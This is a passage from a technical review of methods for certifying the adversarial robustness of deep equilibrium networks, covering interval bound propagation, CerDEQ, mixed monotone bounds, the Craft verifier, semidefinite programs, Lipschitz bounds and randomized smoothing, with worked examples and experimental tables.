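With α = 0.1, the iterates are 0.1, 0.16, 0.196 and so on, approaching 0.25. The damped iteration converges whenever α is below 2m/L², where L is the largest factor by which I − W can lengthen a vector. In the example, m and L are both 4, so α has to be below 0.5.

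Winston and Kolter also use Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which usually takes fewer steps and alternates between applying the activation and solving a linear system. It converges for every α > 0, but it requires inverting I + α(I − W), which takes on the order of n³ operations for n units. The inverse stays the same until the weights change, so the solver can reuse it for every step and every image in a batch.

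### Carrying a box to the limit

Suppose that the inputs x′ lie in a box. The affine rule gives a box [p, q] for the term Ux′ + b, which stays the same at every step. Treating the repeated layer as an ordinary deep network, IBP computes

l_{k+1} = σ(W⁺l_k + W⁻u_k + p)

u_{k+1} = σ(W⁻l_k + W⁺u_k + q),

where W⁺ and W⁻ again contain the positive and negative weights. If these bounds converge, their limit (l, u) satisfies

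(l, u) = σ(M(l, u) + (p, q)), with M = [[W⁺, W⁻], [W⁻, W⁺]].

The limit is an interval fixed point, since one more step of IBP leaves it unchanged. It solves an equilibrium equation with twice as many units as the original. A root-finding method can therefore compute the bounds without going through the layers, and the gradient formula above gives their gradient without storing any intermediate boxes. This makes certified training possible. The final layer is affine, so the last step, including elision, is the same as in a layered network.

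Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, and Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, developed this idea at about the same time. Li, Wang and Lin call the doubled network the adjoint DEQ. For a layered network written as an equilibrium network, the doubled equation gives the ordinary IBP bounds. Because such a network has no feedback, the bounds stop changing once the number of steps reaches the number of layers.

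### Why the limit contains every equilibrium

The soundness proof for layered networks uses induction from the first layer to the last. An equilibrium network has no last layer, so its proof needs an assumption about convergence. Let F be the doubled map, which takes one pair of bounds (l, u) to the next, and suppose F is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, F then has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly to any starting pair gives a sequence that converges to it.

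The original network also has exactly one equilibrium for each allowed input x′. When p and q both equal Ux′ + b, F maps equal bounds to equal bounds and applies the original layer to each. F contracts at the same rate for any p and q, so the original layer is a contraction too.

Let z* be the equilibrium for an allowed input x′. If the bounds start at l₀ = u₀ = z*, the first box contains only z*. Whenever the box at step k contains z*, so does the box at step k + 1, because IBP's new bounds contain σ(Wz + Ux′ + b) for every z in the old box, and this value equals z* when z = z*. Every box therefore contains z*, and so does their limit.

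This starting box depends on x′, but the iteration converges to the same interval fixed point from every starting box. That fixed point therefore contains the equilibrium for every allowed input, and the verifier needs to compute it only once. It also satisfies l ≤ u because it contains at least one point.

### The condition on |W|

What remains is to find out when F contracts. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 never moves two numbers further apart, so it is enough that M shortens every vector by some fixed factor. Li, Wang and Lin state this as ‖M‖₂ < 1, where the spectral norm ‖M‖₂ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. They also prove that

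‖M‖₂ = max(‖W‖₂, ‖|W|‖₂).

The proof uses the centre and radius form, in which W acts on the centre and |W| on the radius. This change of coordinates scales all lengths by the same constant, so the norm of M is the larger of ‖W‖₂ and ‖|W|‖₂. The second is never smaller than the first, because taking absolute values removes all cancellation. The condition is therefore ‖|W|‖₂ < 1.

A condition on W alone would not be enough. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two units and no activation:

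W = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]].

This matrix rotates the plane by 45° and shortens every vector to about 85% of its length, so the network contracts. But every entry of |W| is 0.6, and |W| lengthens the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 1.2. If the input lies within ε of 0 and adds half its value to each unit, the box after k steps has radius 2.5ε(1.2^k − 1), which is about 93ε after 20 steps. The box keeps growing because the wrapping effect is now strong enough to cancel the contraction. The true equilibrium never moves more than 0.96ε in the first coordinate and 0.19ε in the second.

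The interval equation for this network still has a solution. Both radii must satisfy r = 1.2r + 0.5ε, which gives r = −2.5ε. A negative radius puts the lower bound above the upper bound, so a solver that returned this solution would not have found valid bounds.

Davydov and colleagues prove convergence under a weaker condition than ‖|W|‖₂ < 1. They require only that the spectral radius of |W| be below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, and the powers of a matrix shrink to zero exactly when it is below 1. For example, a two-layer network with one unit per layer and a weight of 5 between them can be written as an equilibrium network with W = [[0, 5], [0, 0]]. The spectral norm of |W| is 5, but its spectral radius is 0, and the bounds stop changing after two steps. The proof of containment still applies when the spectral radius of |W| is below 1, because F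 then contracts if we measure each unit on a suitable scale of its own.

### Three networks with one unit

The equation z = ReLU(wz + x), with x in [1, 2], shows how the bounds depend on the weight w. When w < 1, the equilibrium is x/(1 − w), so the true range is easy to compute. The table lists all solutions of the interval equation.

| w | True range of z | Solutions (l, u) | IBP steps started from (0, 0) |
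|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [2, 4] | (2, 4) | converge to (2, 4) |
| −0.5 | [2/3, 4/3] | (0, 2) | converge to (0, 2) |
| −3 | [1/4, 1/2] | (0, 2), (5/8, 1/8), (1, 0) | alternate between (1, 2) and (0, 0) |

For w = 0.5, the interval equations are l = 0.5l + 1 and u = 0.5u + 2. Neither bound depends on the other, so the box is exact.

For w = −0.5, the lower bound depends on the upper one:

l = ReLU(−0.5u + 1), u = ReLU(−0.5l + 2).

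The solution [0, 2] is sound but three times as wide as the true range. Its lower end combines the smallest input, x = 1, with feedback from z = 2. But z never reaches 2 at equilibrium, and it is smallest when x is smallest. A larger input raises z, and the negative feedback partly offsets this increase. IBP does not account for this because it treats the unit's output z and the z fed back into it as unrelated numbers from the same interval.

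The same comparison works for a whole layer if all its ReLUs stay on. If each input coordinate can change by ε, the radii are the row sums of these matrices, multiplied by ε:

smallest box: |(I − W)⁻¹U|

IBP box: (I − |W|)⁻¹|U|.

When the spectral radius of |W| is below 1, the inverses (I − W)⁻¹ and (I − |W|)⁻¹ equal the infinite sums I + W + W² + … and I + |W| + |W|² + …. Each term is the effect of one more pass through the layer. For w = −0.5, the first sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − … = 2/3 and the second is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. IBP therefore ignores cancellation between different depths as well as within each layer. The two boxes are equal if W and U have no negative entries.

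*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) argues that IBP usually certifies too small a radius because errors accumulate in deep networks. In an equilibrium network, the condition on |W| keeps the accumulated error finite even though the depth is infinite. The error can still be large, because the second sum grows without limit as the spectral radius of |W| approaches 1.

For w = −3, the network is a valid monDEQ with one equilibrium per input, but the interval equation has three solutions, two of which have a lower bound above the upper bound. In *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021) consider another class of networks. They guarantee a unique equilibrium by requiring that, in each row of W, the sum of the diagonal weight and the absolute values of the other weights is below 1, possibly after rescaling the units. This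 condition also allows a diagonal weight of −3, and they note that, as in the example above, a unique equilibrium does not in general guarantee a unique solution of the IBP equation.

The remaining solution, [0, 2], is sound, although the contraction proof doesn't cover it. IBP maps this box to itself, so for any allowed input the layer maps every point in the box to a point in the box. Since the layer is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point in the box, which must be the network's only equilibrium. The condition on |W| is therefore sufficient but not necessary for sound bounds. Without it, a verifier has to check that its solution satisfies l ≤ u. For the two networks with negative weights, Davydov and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by treating a unit's effect on itself separately.

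### Stopping before the limit

The iteration must stop after finitely many steps, and whether the resulting box is valid depends on the starting box. Li, Wang and Lin start both bounds at zero. With w = 0.5 and x in [1, 2], the upper bound then rises towards its limit, so it is still too low when the iteration stops. If the first box is [0, 10] instead, the boxes shrink towards the limit and contain it at every step.

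| Step | Started from [0, 0] | Started from [0, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | [1, 7] |
| 2 | [1.5, 3] | [1.5, 5.5] |
| 3 | [1.75, 3.5] | [1.75, 4.75] |
| Limit | [2, 4] | [2, 4] |

For x = 2 the equilibrium is 4, and none of the boxes in the middle column contains it before the limit. Each box does contain the network's output after the same number of steps from zero. For example, the network's first iterate is x, which lies in [1, 2]. Li, Wang and Lin prove by induction that the bounds contain the iterate at every step, and then take the limit. Their proof also states that the equilibrium itself lies between the bounds at every step. The table shows that this is false, but their conclusion about the limit is still correct.

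The boxes in the right-hand column are valid at every step, because the first one contains all the equilibria and each IBP step keeps them in the box. Stopping early therefore only loosens the bounds. For a ReLU layer, such a first box is easy to find if every row of |W| sums to at most some c < 1. Let H be the largest absolute value in p and q. The largest coordinate of any equilibrium is at most c times itself plus H, and no coordinate is negative, so all coordinates lie in [0, H/(1 − c)]. In the example, H = 2 and c = 0.5, which gives [0, 4].

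Fast solvers don't apply plain IBP steps, so they don't keep the equilibria inside the box at each step, even if they start from a valid box. A verifier can still use them and check the result afterwards. It widens the computed box slightly, applies one IBP step, and accepts the widened box if the resulting box lies inside it. By Brouwer's theorem, the accepted box contains an equilibrium for every allowed input, and if equilibria are unique, it contains all of them. For example, one step takes [1.9, 4.1] to [1.95, 4.05], which proves that [1.9, 4.1] is valid however the solver found it.

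The network's own solver also stops early. With w = 0.5 and x = 1, ten steps from zero give 1.998, which lies outside the exact box [2, 4]. A certificate for the equilibrium therefore applies to a running network only if the margin covers the solver's error. Rounding causes a similar problem in layered networks, but solver error can be much larger because users often choose a loose tolerance to save time.

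### IBP-MonDEQ and CerDEQ

For certified training, Wei and Kolter use a layer called IBP-MonDEQ, which restricts the weights so that the interval equation always has exactly one solution, even as the weights change. They interpret this solution as the result of applying IBP to an infinitely deep network with shared weights. They find this interesting because IBP bounds are typically unstable in deep networks.

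Davydov and colleagues object that the iteration converges only under strong conditions, which limit what the network can represent. For a single unit, a monDEQ can use any w below 1, but the contraction condition for the interval equation requires w to lie between −1 and 1.

CerDEQ, the method of Li, Wang and Lin, enforces ‖|W|‖₂ < 1 in a different way. An obvious option is to divide W by the larger of ‖W‖₂ and ‖|W|‖₂ whenever that norm gets too big, but in their experiments, normalising the weights by the spectral norm shrank many of W's singular values almost to zero during training. These values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space in different directions, so a layer with many tiny ones behaves as if it had fewer units.

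CerDEQ therefore replaces W after each training step with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. It first shrinks W until all singular values are below 1, and then repeats an update that changes each singular value s to

(15s − 10s³ + 3s⁵)/8.

This moves every s between 0 and 1 towards 1. Li, Wang and Lin repeat the step five times, which takes a singular value of 0.1, for example, to 0.19, 0.34, 0.59, 0.88 and finally 0.996.

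Orthogonality does not make the boxes converge. The rotation by 45° is orthogonal, but taking absolute values raises its norm from 1 to √2. For an orthogonal matrix O with m rows and n columns, where m ≤ n, Li, Wang and Lin prove

1 ≤ ‖|O|‖₂ ≤ √m ≤ √n.

The upper limit is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is at least as large as the spectral norm and doesn't change when the entries are replaced by their absolute values. Each row of O has length 1, so the squared entries sum to m and the limit is √m. CerDEQ then divides the orthogonal matrix by √n, so that ‖|W|‖₂ is at most 1. Each channel also has a learned scale γ, which CerDEQ keeps between 0 and 1 to ensure convergence.

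In a convolution, n is the number of input channels times the size of the filter. For a 3 × 3 filter with m input and m output channels, n is 9m, so dividing by √n limits the norm of the filter's matrix to at most 1/3. But each pixel appears in up to nine of the patches that the filter multiplies, so the norm of the whole convolution can be up to three times that of the filter's matrix, which brings the bound back to 1. The convolution therefore needs the larger factor √n, although √m would be enough for a fully connected layer.

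This scaling makes the feedback very weak. In a fully connected layer with 700 units, every singular value of W is 1/√700, or about 0.04. Starting from zero, the first iterate, σ(Ux + b), is therefore within 4% of the equilibrium, relative to the equilibrium's length, and the second is within 0.15%. Although the layer has infinite depth in principle, it computes almost the same function as two ordinary layers.

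For typical orthogonal matrices, dividing by √n is not much stricter than the condition on |W| requires. The entries of a large random orthogonal matrix O have an average absolute value of about 0.8/√n, so ‖|O|‖₂ is about 0.8√n. Dividing O by √n gives ‖|W|‖₂ of about 0.8, close to the limit of 1. Dense weights with mixed signs therefore have to be tiny for the boxes to converge. Sparse weights allow strong feedback, for example if each unit feeds only one other, but CerDEQ divides those weights by √n as well.

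The weights in U need no such restriction, because they don't take part in the feedback, but their initial size affects how wide the first boxes are. Li, Wang and Lin adapt Shi and colleagues' argument that a ReLU halves the average box width when the weights are random. Let D be the average width of a layer's output box, D_in the average width of its input box, and n_u the number of inputs. At the interval fixed point,

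D ≤ ½(√n‖W‖₂ · D + n_u · E|U| · D_in),

where E|U| is the average absolute value of the weights in U. Solving for D gives

D/D_in ≤ n_u · E|U| / (2 − √n‖W‖₂) ≤ n_u · E|U|,

since √n‖W‖₂ is at most 1 after the scaling. Gaussian weights with standard deviation √(π/2)/n_u have E|U| = 1/n_u, so the boxes do not grow on average. This is half the standard deviation that Shi and colleagues use for layered networks, because the feedback can add back the width that the ReLU removes. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the new initialisation gave narrower output boxes over the first five epochs.

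CerDEQ also has to replace some of the batch normalisation that Shi and colleagues found useful. It can normalise Ux as usual, because this term is computed once, before the solver starts. But the running mean and variance of the equilibrium state are not available while the solver computes the bounds, so Li, Wang and Lin use the learned scales γ and constant terms instead.

The CIFAR-10 network has three equilibrium layers, two convolutional and one fully connected, and the Tiny ImageNet network has one more convolutional layer. Each layer's output box is the next layer's input box. The training loss combines the certified and clean losses with Shi and colleagues' two penalties. Li, Wang and Lin solve the equations with Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier iterates to predict the solution, and train with an approximate gradient.

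According to the CerDEQ paper, CerDEQ differs from IBP-MonDEQ mainly in its initialisation, its scaling and its orthogonal weights, which IBP-MonDEQ's parameterisation cannot produce. CerDEQ also does not need the extra setting m, and it works for several kinds of equilibrium network, while IBP-MonDEQ works only for monDEQs.

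## Which other methods bound an equilibrium network, and are they tighter?

IBP's bounds are loose for a unit with negative feedback to itself, because it lets the unit's output and the value fed back vary independently, even though they are the same number. Jafarpour et al. and Davydov et al. remove this error with a small change to the interval equation, which they call the mixed monotone approach. Other researchers replace the box with a shape that keeps more information, or bound the network's sensitivity instead of its outputs.

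### Leaving the diagonal unsplit

The mixed monotone approach splits W by sign as IBP does, except on the diagonal. When it computes the lower bound of unit i, it multiplies W_ii by unit i's own lower bound even if W_ii is negative.

The corresponding split of W has two parts. The Metzler part ⌈W⌉ contains the whole diagonal and the positive weights off the diagonal. The remainder ⌊W⌋ contains the negative weights off the diagonal. For example,

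W = [[−2, 3], [−1, 0.5]] gives ⌈W⌉ = [[−2, 3], [0, 0.5]] and ⌊W⌋ = [[0, 0], [−1, 0]].

With [p, q] again the box for Ux′ + b, the new bounds solve

l = σ(⌈W⌉l + ⌊W⌋u + p)

u = σ(⌈W⌉u + ⌊W⌋l + q).

This is sound because of how the state behaves when it moves continuously towards its equilibrium, with velocity −z + σ(Wz + Ux′ + b). A path that starts inside the box can cross the lower face for unit i only when z_i = l_i. The unit then feeds exactly l_i back into itself, while the other units are between their bounds. By the first equation, coordinate i of σ(Wz + Ux′ + b) is therefore at least l_i, so z_i is not falling and the path cannot leave. If every path ends at the network's only equilibrium, that equilibrium is in the box.

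### When the bounds exist

The approach needs a condition on W, which uses a quantity called a matrix measure. Give each unit i a positive weight η_i, and let

μ∞(W) = max_i ( W_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (η_j/η_i)|W_ij| ).

The corresponding matrix norm uses |W_ii| instead of W_ii. Because the measure keeps the sign of the diagonal entries, strong negative self-feedback can lower it below zero.

To ensure a unique equilibrium, Jafarpour and colleagues require that μ∞(W) < 1 for some choice of η. They prove that the bound equations then also have exactly one solution (l, u), with l ≤ u, and that the equilibrium for every allowed input lies between l and u. Plain IBP has no such guarantee, as the case w = −3 showed.

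Repeating the equations directly may still fail to converge, so the solver averages each new pair of bounds with the old one:

(l, u) ← (1 − α)(l, u) + α · (right-hand sides).

The step size α can be at most 1/(1 + d), where d is the absolute value of the most negative diagonal weight, or 0 if no diagonal weight is negative. This limit keeps (1 − α) + αW_ii from going below zero, so raising a unit's lower bound at one step never lowers it at the next. For w = −3 the limit is 1/4. Starting from bounds (0, 0) with x in [1, 2], one step of that size gives 1/4 · (1, 2) = (1/4, 1/2), which is the solution.

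Here are the bounds for the two single units with negative weights, and for a third network in which the first unit's feedback takes a detour:

| Network, with x in [1, 2] | True range | IBP | Mixed monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = ReLU(−0.5z + x) | [2/3, 4/3] | [0, 2] | [2/3, 4/3] |
| z = ReLU(−3z + x) | [1/4, 1/2] | [0, 2], but the steps alternate | [1/4, 1/2] |
| z₁ = ReLU(−0.5z₂ + x), z₂ = ReLU(z₁) | [2/3, 4/3] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

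The mixed monotone bounds are exact for any single unit with a weight below 1. The third network computes the same function as the first, because z₂ is a copy of z₁. But its feedback runs through off-diagonal weights, and the bounds lose their entire advantage, because the approach corrects only the dependence lost in a unit's direct effect on itself.

### Never looser than IBP

Davydov and colleagues compare the two methods in theory. A layered network written as an equilibrium network has zeros on the diagonal of W because no unit feeds into itself. The Metzler split is then the same as the ordinary split by sign, so the mixed monotone bounds equal the IBP bounds. The condition on μ∞(W) always holds for such a network, because making η grow fast enough from one layer to the next shrinks every term in the sum.

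For a general W, they prove that if the spectral radius of |W| is below 1, which guarantees that the IBP steps converge, then the condition on μ∞(W) also holds and the mixed monotone box lies inside the IBP box. When W_ii is negative, W_ii·l_i ≥ W_ii·u_i, so one mixed monotone step from the IBP box can only raise the lower bounds and reduce the upper ones. The printed proof sets α to 1, which the convergence theorem does not allow with negative diagonal weights, but the argument also works with a smaller α.

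If all ReLUs stay active and each input coordinate can change by up to ε, the radii are ε times the row sums of (I − M)⁻¹|U|, where M is W with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. IBP uses |W| instead of M, so the two bounds differ only when some diagonal entries of W are negative.

The mixed monotone condition can be much weaker than IBP's. The earlier rotation W = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], which made the IBP boxes grow without bound, has a measure of 1.2 at best, so the mixed monotone approach offers no guarantee either. Reversing the sign of the diagonal gives 0.6 · [[−1, 1], [−1, −1]]. The IBP boxes still grow without bound because |W| is unchanged, but the measure falls to 0. With the same input as before, the mixed monotone radius is 0.5ε for both units, while the true radii are 0.38ε and 0.17ε.

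The condition on μ∞(W) excludes some monDEQs, such as the first rotation. It also admits some networks that are not monDEQs, such as the two-layer network with a weight of 5 between its layers.

Training can enforce the condition directly. With equal weights η, one takes a free matrix T and subtracts from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row, which gives a matrix whose measure is at most 0. Jafarpour and colleagues trained such a network, called a NEMON, with 100 units on MNIST without a certified loss, then computed certificates for all 10,000 test images.

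| Method | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 2.3 s |
| IBP | 218.1 s |
| Mixed monotone, separate logit boxes | 9.1 s |
| Mixed monotone, with elision | 11.3 s |

IBP certified no images at any tested radius. The mixed monotone bounds certified more images than the Lipschitz bound, and adding elision, introduced as a "relative classifier variable", certified more still. Certified accuracy remained well below accuracy under attack, especially at larger radii.

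This comparison puts IBP at a disadvantage because subtracting row sums makes the diagonal strongly negative, where IBP is weakest, and because the training did not reward narrow IBP boxes. In a small example with two units and weaker feedback, the difference was modest. IBP bounded the first output by [0.03, 1.73], and the mixed monotone approach bounded it by [0.39, 1.61].

Computing the bounds takes about as much work as solving the original network twice, which is little enough to do at every training step. Davydov and colleagues trained networks this way.

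### Zonotopes and the inclusion check

A zonotope would solve the detour problem. In the third network above, we can write x = 1.5 + 0.5e with e in [−1, 1]. Both units then depend on the same e, and repeating the layer takes each of them to 1 + e/3, which gives the exact range. But before it can stop, a verifier has to show that one more step maps the current set into itself, and deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete. The zonotope also gains new variables at every step.

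*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* introduces a verifier for monDEQs, Craft, that gets around both difficulties. Craft uses sets of the form

a + Ae + diag(b)h, where all coordinates of e and h lie in [−1, 1].

This is a zonotope plus a box with radii b. Before each inclusion check, Craft replaces the current set with a slightly larger one whose matrix A is square and invertible. That keeps the number of variables constant and makes the check easy.

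If the two sets have no box parts and share a centre a, the old set is a + Ae and the new one is a + A′e′. Any point of the new set equals a + A(A⁻¹A′e′), so it lies in the old set if every coordinate of A⁻¹A′e′ is between −1 and 1. This is true for every e′ if each row of |A⁻¹A′| sums to at most 1. Differences between the centres and between the boxes add a second term to the row sums. The check can miss an inclusion but never reports a false one. For n units, it takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with at least n⁶ for an earlier approximate method.

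Craft applies steps of the network's solver to whole sets, normally starting with Peaceman–Rachford splitting. Once a step maps a set into itself, a solver that starts in the set stays in it. Since the solver converges to the equilibrium for each input, the set contains all of these equilibria. Craft then applies more steps to shrink the set. The later sets need not lie inside one another, but each still contains every equilibrium, because a solver step does not change an equilibrium.

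One experiment measured what each part contributes, using an 87-unit MNIST network, 100 test images and ε = 0.05. PGD found no adversarial example for 75 of the images.

| Version of Craft | Images with a valid set | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Box only, no zonotope | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Certifying only with sets that pass the inclusion check | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
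| No deliberate enlargement of the sets | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |
| No tuning of the ReLU slopes | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |

Boxes again certified nothing on a network trained without them. The third row shows that a set loose enough to pass the check can't certify anything until further steps shrink it. The fourth row is counterintuitive because enlarging the set first makes an inclusion easier to find, since a very tight set is hard to shrink further.

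Craft also handles larger networks. On a convolutional MNIST network with 648 units, it certified 68 of 100 images at ε = 0.05, while 80 were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 800 units, it certified 29 of 100 images at ε = 2/255, while 32 withstood PGD, so Craft missed at most three robust images. The certified count is low mostly because the network classified only 55 of the unperturbed images correctly.

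Craft is not guaranteed to find a valid set, because the true sets might never map into themselves and approximation errors might make the computed ones diverge. However, with Peaceman–Rachford splitting, it found a valid set for every image in these tests.

### Semidefinite programs

One can also avoid iteration altogether. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, describe the equilibrium by polynomial constraints. For a ReLU with input t and output s,

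s = ReLU(t) if and only if s(s − t) = 0, s ≥ t and s ≥ 0.

Substituting z for s and Wz + Ux + b for t gives constraints that describe all equilibria exactly. The verifier then maximises f_i − f_y under these constraints for each wrong class i.

The products of variables make this problem as hard as complete verification, so Chen and colleagues relax it. They collect 1, the inputs and the units in one vector v and consider the matrix vvᵀ, whose entries include every product of two variables. The constraints are linear in these entries. Only the requirement that the matrix have the form vvᵀ remains difficult, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

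The problem is still large, with a matrix of 872 rows for an MNIST image and a network of 87 units. Certifying one image requires solving up to nine programs, which take about 150 seconds each. Chen and colleagues say their solver can handle up to about 5,000 rows, and they tested no network with more than 87 units.

Another method computes a single ellipsoid that contains all possible outputs. It took about 500 seconds per image. At ε = 0.01 it certified 92% of 100 images, compared with 99% for the direct method, and at ε = 0.05 it certified none, compared with 24%.

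The Craft experiments include a comparison with the direct method on two MNIST networks. Each cell in the last two columns gives both the number of images certified out of 100 and the average time per correctly classified image.

| Units | ε | Not fooled by PGD | Semidefinite program | Craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.02 | 95 | 88 (358 s) | 94 (9 s) |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 (196 s) | 36 (17 s) |
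| 87 | 0.02 | 98 | 92 (1,187 s) | 98 (3 s) |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 (600 s) | 30 (16 s) |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42 | 5 (388 s) | 5 (15 s) |

Craft certified at least as many images in every row and was between 11 and about 450 times as fast. Chen and colleagues used only the simplest of a series of relaxations. The later ones approach the true maximum under mild conditions, but their matrices grow so quickly that solving them is infeasible for networks of this size.

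### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. If each logit has Lipschitz constant L, a margin above 2Lε at the original image certifies the prediction for perturbations of size up to ε. The same L applies to every image, and in SortNet it is 1.

Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, proved a simple bound for monDEQs. Take two inputs that differ by e, and let d be the difference between their equilibria. The argument that showed the equilibrium to be unique, with the extra term Ue, then gives

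m‖d‖² ≤ dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀUe ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖U‖₂ · ‖e‖,

so ‖d‖ ≤ (‖U‖₂/m)‖e‖. The bound does not involve depth, whereas common bounds for layered networks weaken as layers are added.

These lengths are Euclidean (ℓ2), and the bound is much less useful for ℓ∞ perturbations. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of 28ε, and the bound has to allow for the worst direction. Chen and colleagues also used a semidefinite program to compute Lipschitz constants for the 87-unit network. Their constant was only 3% smaller than the simple one for ℓ2 changes, but for ℓ∞ changes the simple constant was about 7.6 times as large as theirs. Even so, their constant certified 24% of the images at ε = 0.01, while the direct semidefinite method certified 99%.

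This weakness comes partly from using one constant for all inputs, which must be large enough for the region where the network is most sensitive. A local constant, valid only in the ball around one image, is better but harder to compute. Davydov and colleagues prove that even the exact local constant never gives a narrower box than the smallest box around the true outputs. This supports computing boxes, but not any particular approximation to the smallest one.

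Lipschitz bounds are more useful in training. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) constructs W from free matrices so that the whole network satisfies any chosen constant L, with almost no extra computation, but small constants reduce accuracy. *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows that this construction includes monDEQs and several layered architectures with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as special cases, and that converting these networks to this form preserves the constant. One can therefore train a layered network first, rewrite it as an equilibrium network and continue training. Havens et al. report that this improves certified accuracy under ℓ2 changes. The most recent work, *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026), concerns equilibrium networks that process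 an image at several resolutions at once.

### Randomized smoothing

All the methods so far restrict W, and none of the experiments goes beyond small images. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, accept a weaker kind of guarantee to lift both limits. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. If the true probability of that class is at least p, with p above 1/2, the new classifier's answer is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

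R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give R = 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from 10,000 noisy copies of the image. The certificate therefore holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

Solving for an equilibrium 10,000 times took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88.3 seconds per ImageNet image. Gao and colleagues save time by starting the solver for each noisy copy from the solution for an earlier one, which is usually close to the new solution. But each prediction then depends on earlier ones, which invalidates the statistics. For example, if the solver did nothing, every prediction would repeat the first.

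To correct for this, they solve a small random sample of the copies again from scratch and use it to estimate an upper bound on how often the fast solver predicted the winning class when the full solver would not have. They then discard that share of the winning class's votes. If the fast solver assigns 9,500 of 10,000 copies to the winning class and the bound is 2%, 9,310 votes count. The 99.9% guarantee covers both estimates together.

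| Dataset and σ | ℓ2 radius | Full solver | Three steps from an earlier solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.25 | 55% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.5 | 45% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 1.5 | 12% | 11% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 33% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 3.0 | 11% | 11% |

The faster version needs 2.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 27.5 on ImageNet, and hardly changes the certified accuracy.

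An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 2/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.43. The 45% certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 are therefore also certified at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. At 8/255 the distance can reach 1.74, which is beyond the largest radius in the table, and only 12% are certified even at that largest radius. Larger images need a larger ℓ2 radius to cover the same ℓ∞ radius, and Jafarpour and colleagues cite theoretical limits on what smoothing can certify against ℓ∞ changes.

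### Choosing between them

The table compares the methods, with times from the experiments above. "Certain" means that the guarantee is not statistical.

| Method | Norm | Guarantee | Cost | Restriction on W | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ℓ∞ | certain | about two solves per image | spectral radius of \|W\| below 1 | yes |
| Mixed monotone | ℓ∞ | certain | about two solves per image | μ∞(W) below 1 for some η | yes |
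| Craft | ℓ∞ | certain | 1 to 41 s per image | monDEQ | no |
| Semidefinite program | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and others | certain | up to 1,388 s per image with 87 units | monDEQ with ReLU | no |
| Lipschitz bound for monDEQs | ℓ2, weak for ℓ∞ | certain | one constant for all images | monDEQ | yes |
| Serialized smoothing | ℓ2 | at least 99.9% probability | 2.6 s on CIFAR-10, 27.5 s on ImageNet | none | only noisy images |

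For certified training against ℓ∞ changes, the mixed monotone approach is the natural replacement for plain IBP. It takes about as much computation, allows more matrices, and its bounds are never looser where both methods apply. For a finished monDEQ trained without interval bounds, Craft has the best ℓ∞ results of the methods tested on such networks.

None of these experiments ran Craft and the mixed monotone approach on the same network. Craft should be tighter wherever much of the feedback passes through other units, as in the network with the detour. But Jafarpour and colleagues certified 10,000 images in 11 seconds, and Craft often needs longer than that for a single image, so a fair comparison would also have to include how many more images Craft certifies with the extra computation.

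## Do equilibrium networks certify better than layered networks?

Li, Wang and Lin conclude from their CerDEQ experiments that equilibrium networks suit certified training better than layered networks do. Davydov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a smaller experiment on MNIST. Wei and Kolter claim only that their IBP-MonDEQ layer achieves certified robustness "comparable" to that of layered networks of similar size. All three papers appeared in 2022, and certified training of layered networks has improved since then.

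### The argument from box growth

Li, Wang and Lin point out that a layered network usually needs many layers to represent complicated functions, but each extra layer can widen the IBP boxes and make certified training harder. They trained convolutional networks of 5 to 10 layers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found the results for the deep ones unsatisfactory. They also note that wide residual networks and ResNeXt, a residual design with parallel branches in each block, usually beat plain convolutional networks in ordinary training but not in certified training.

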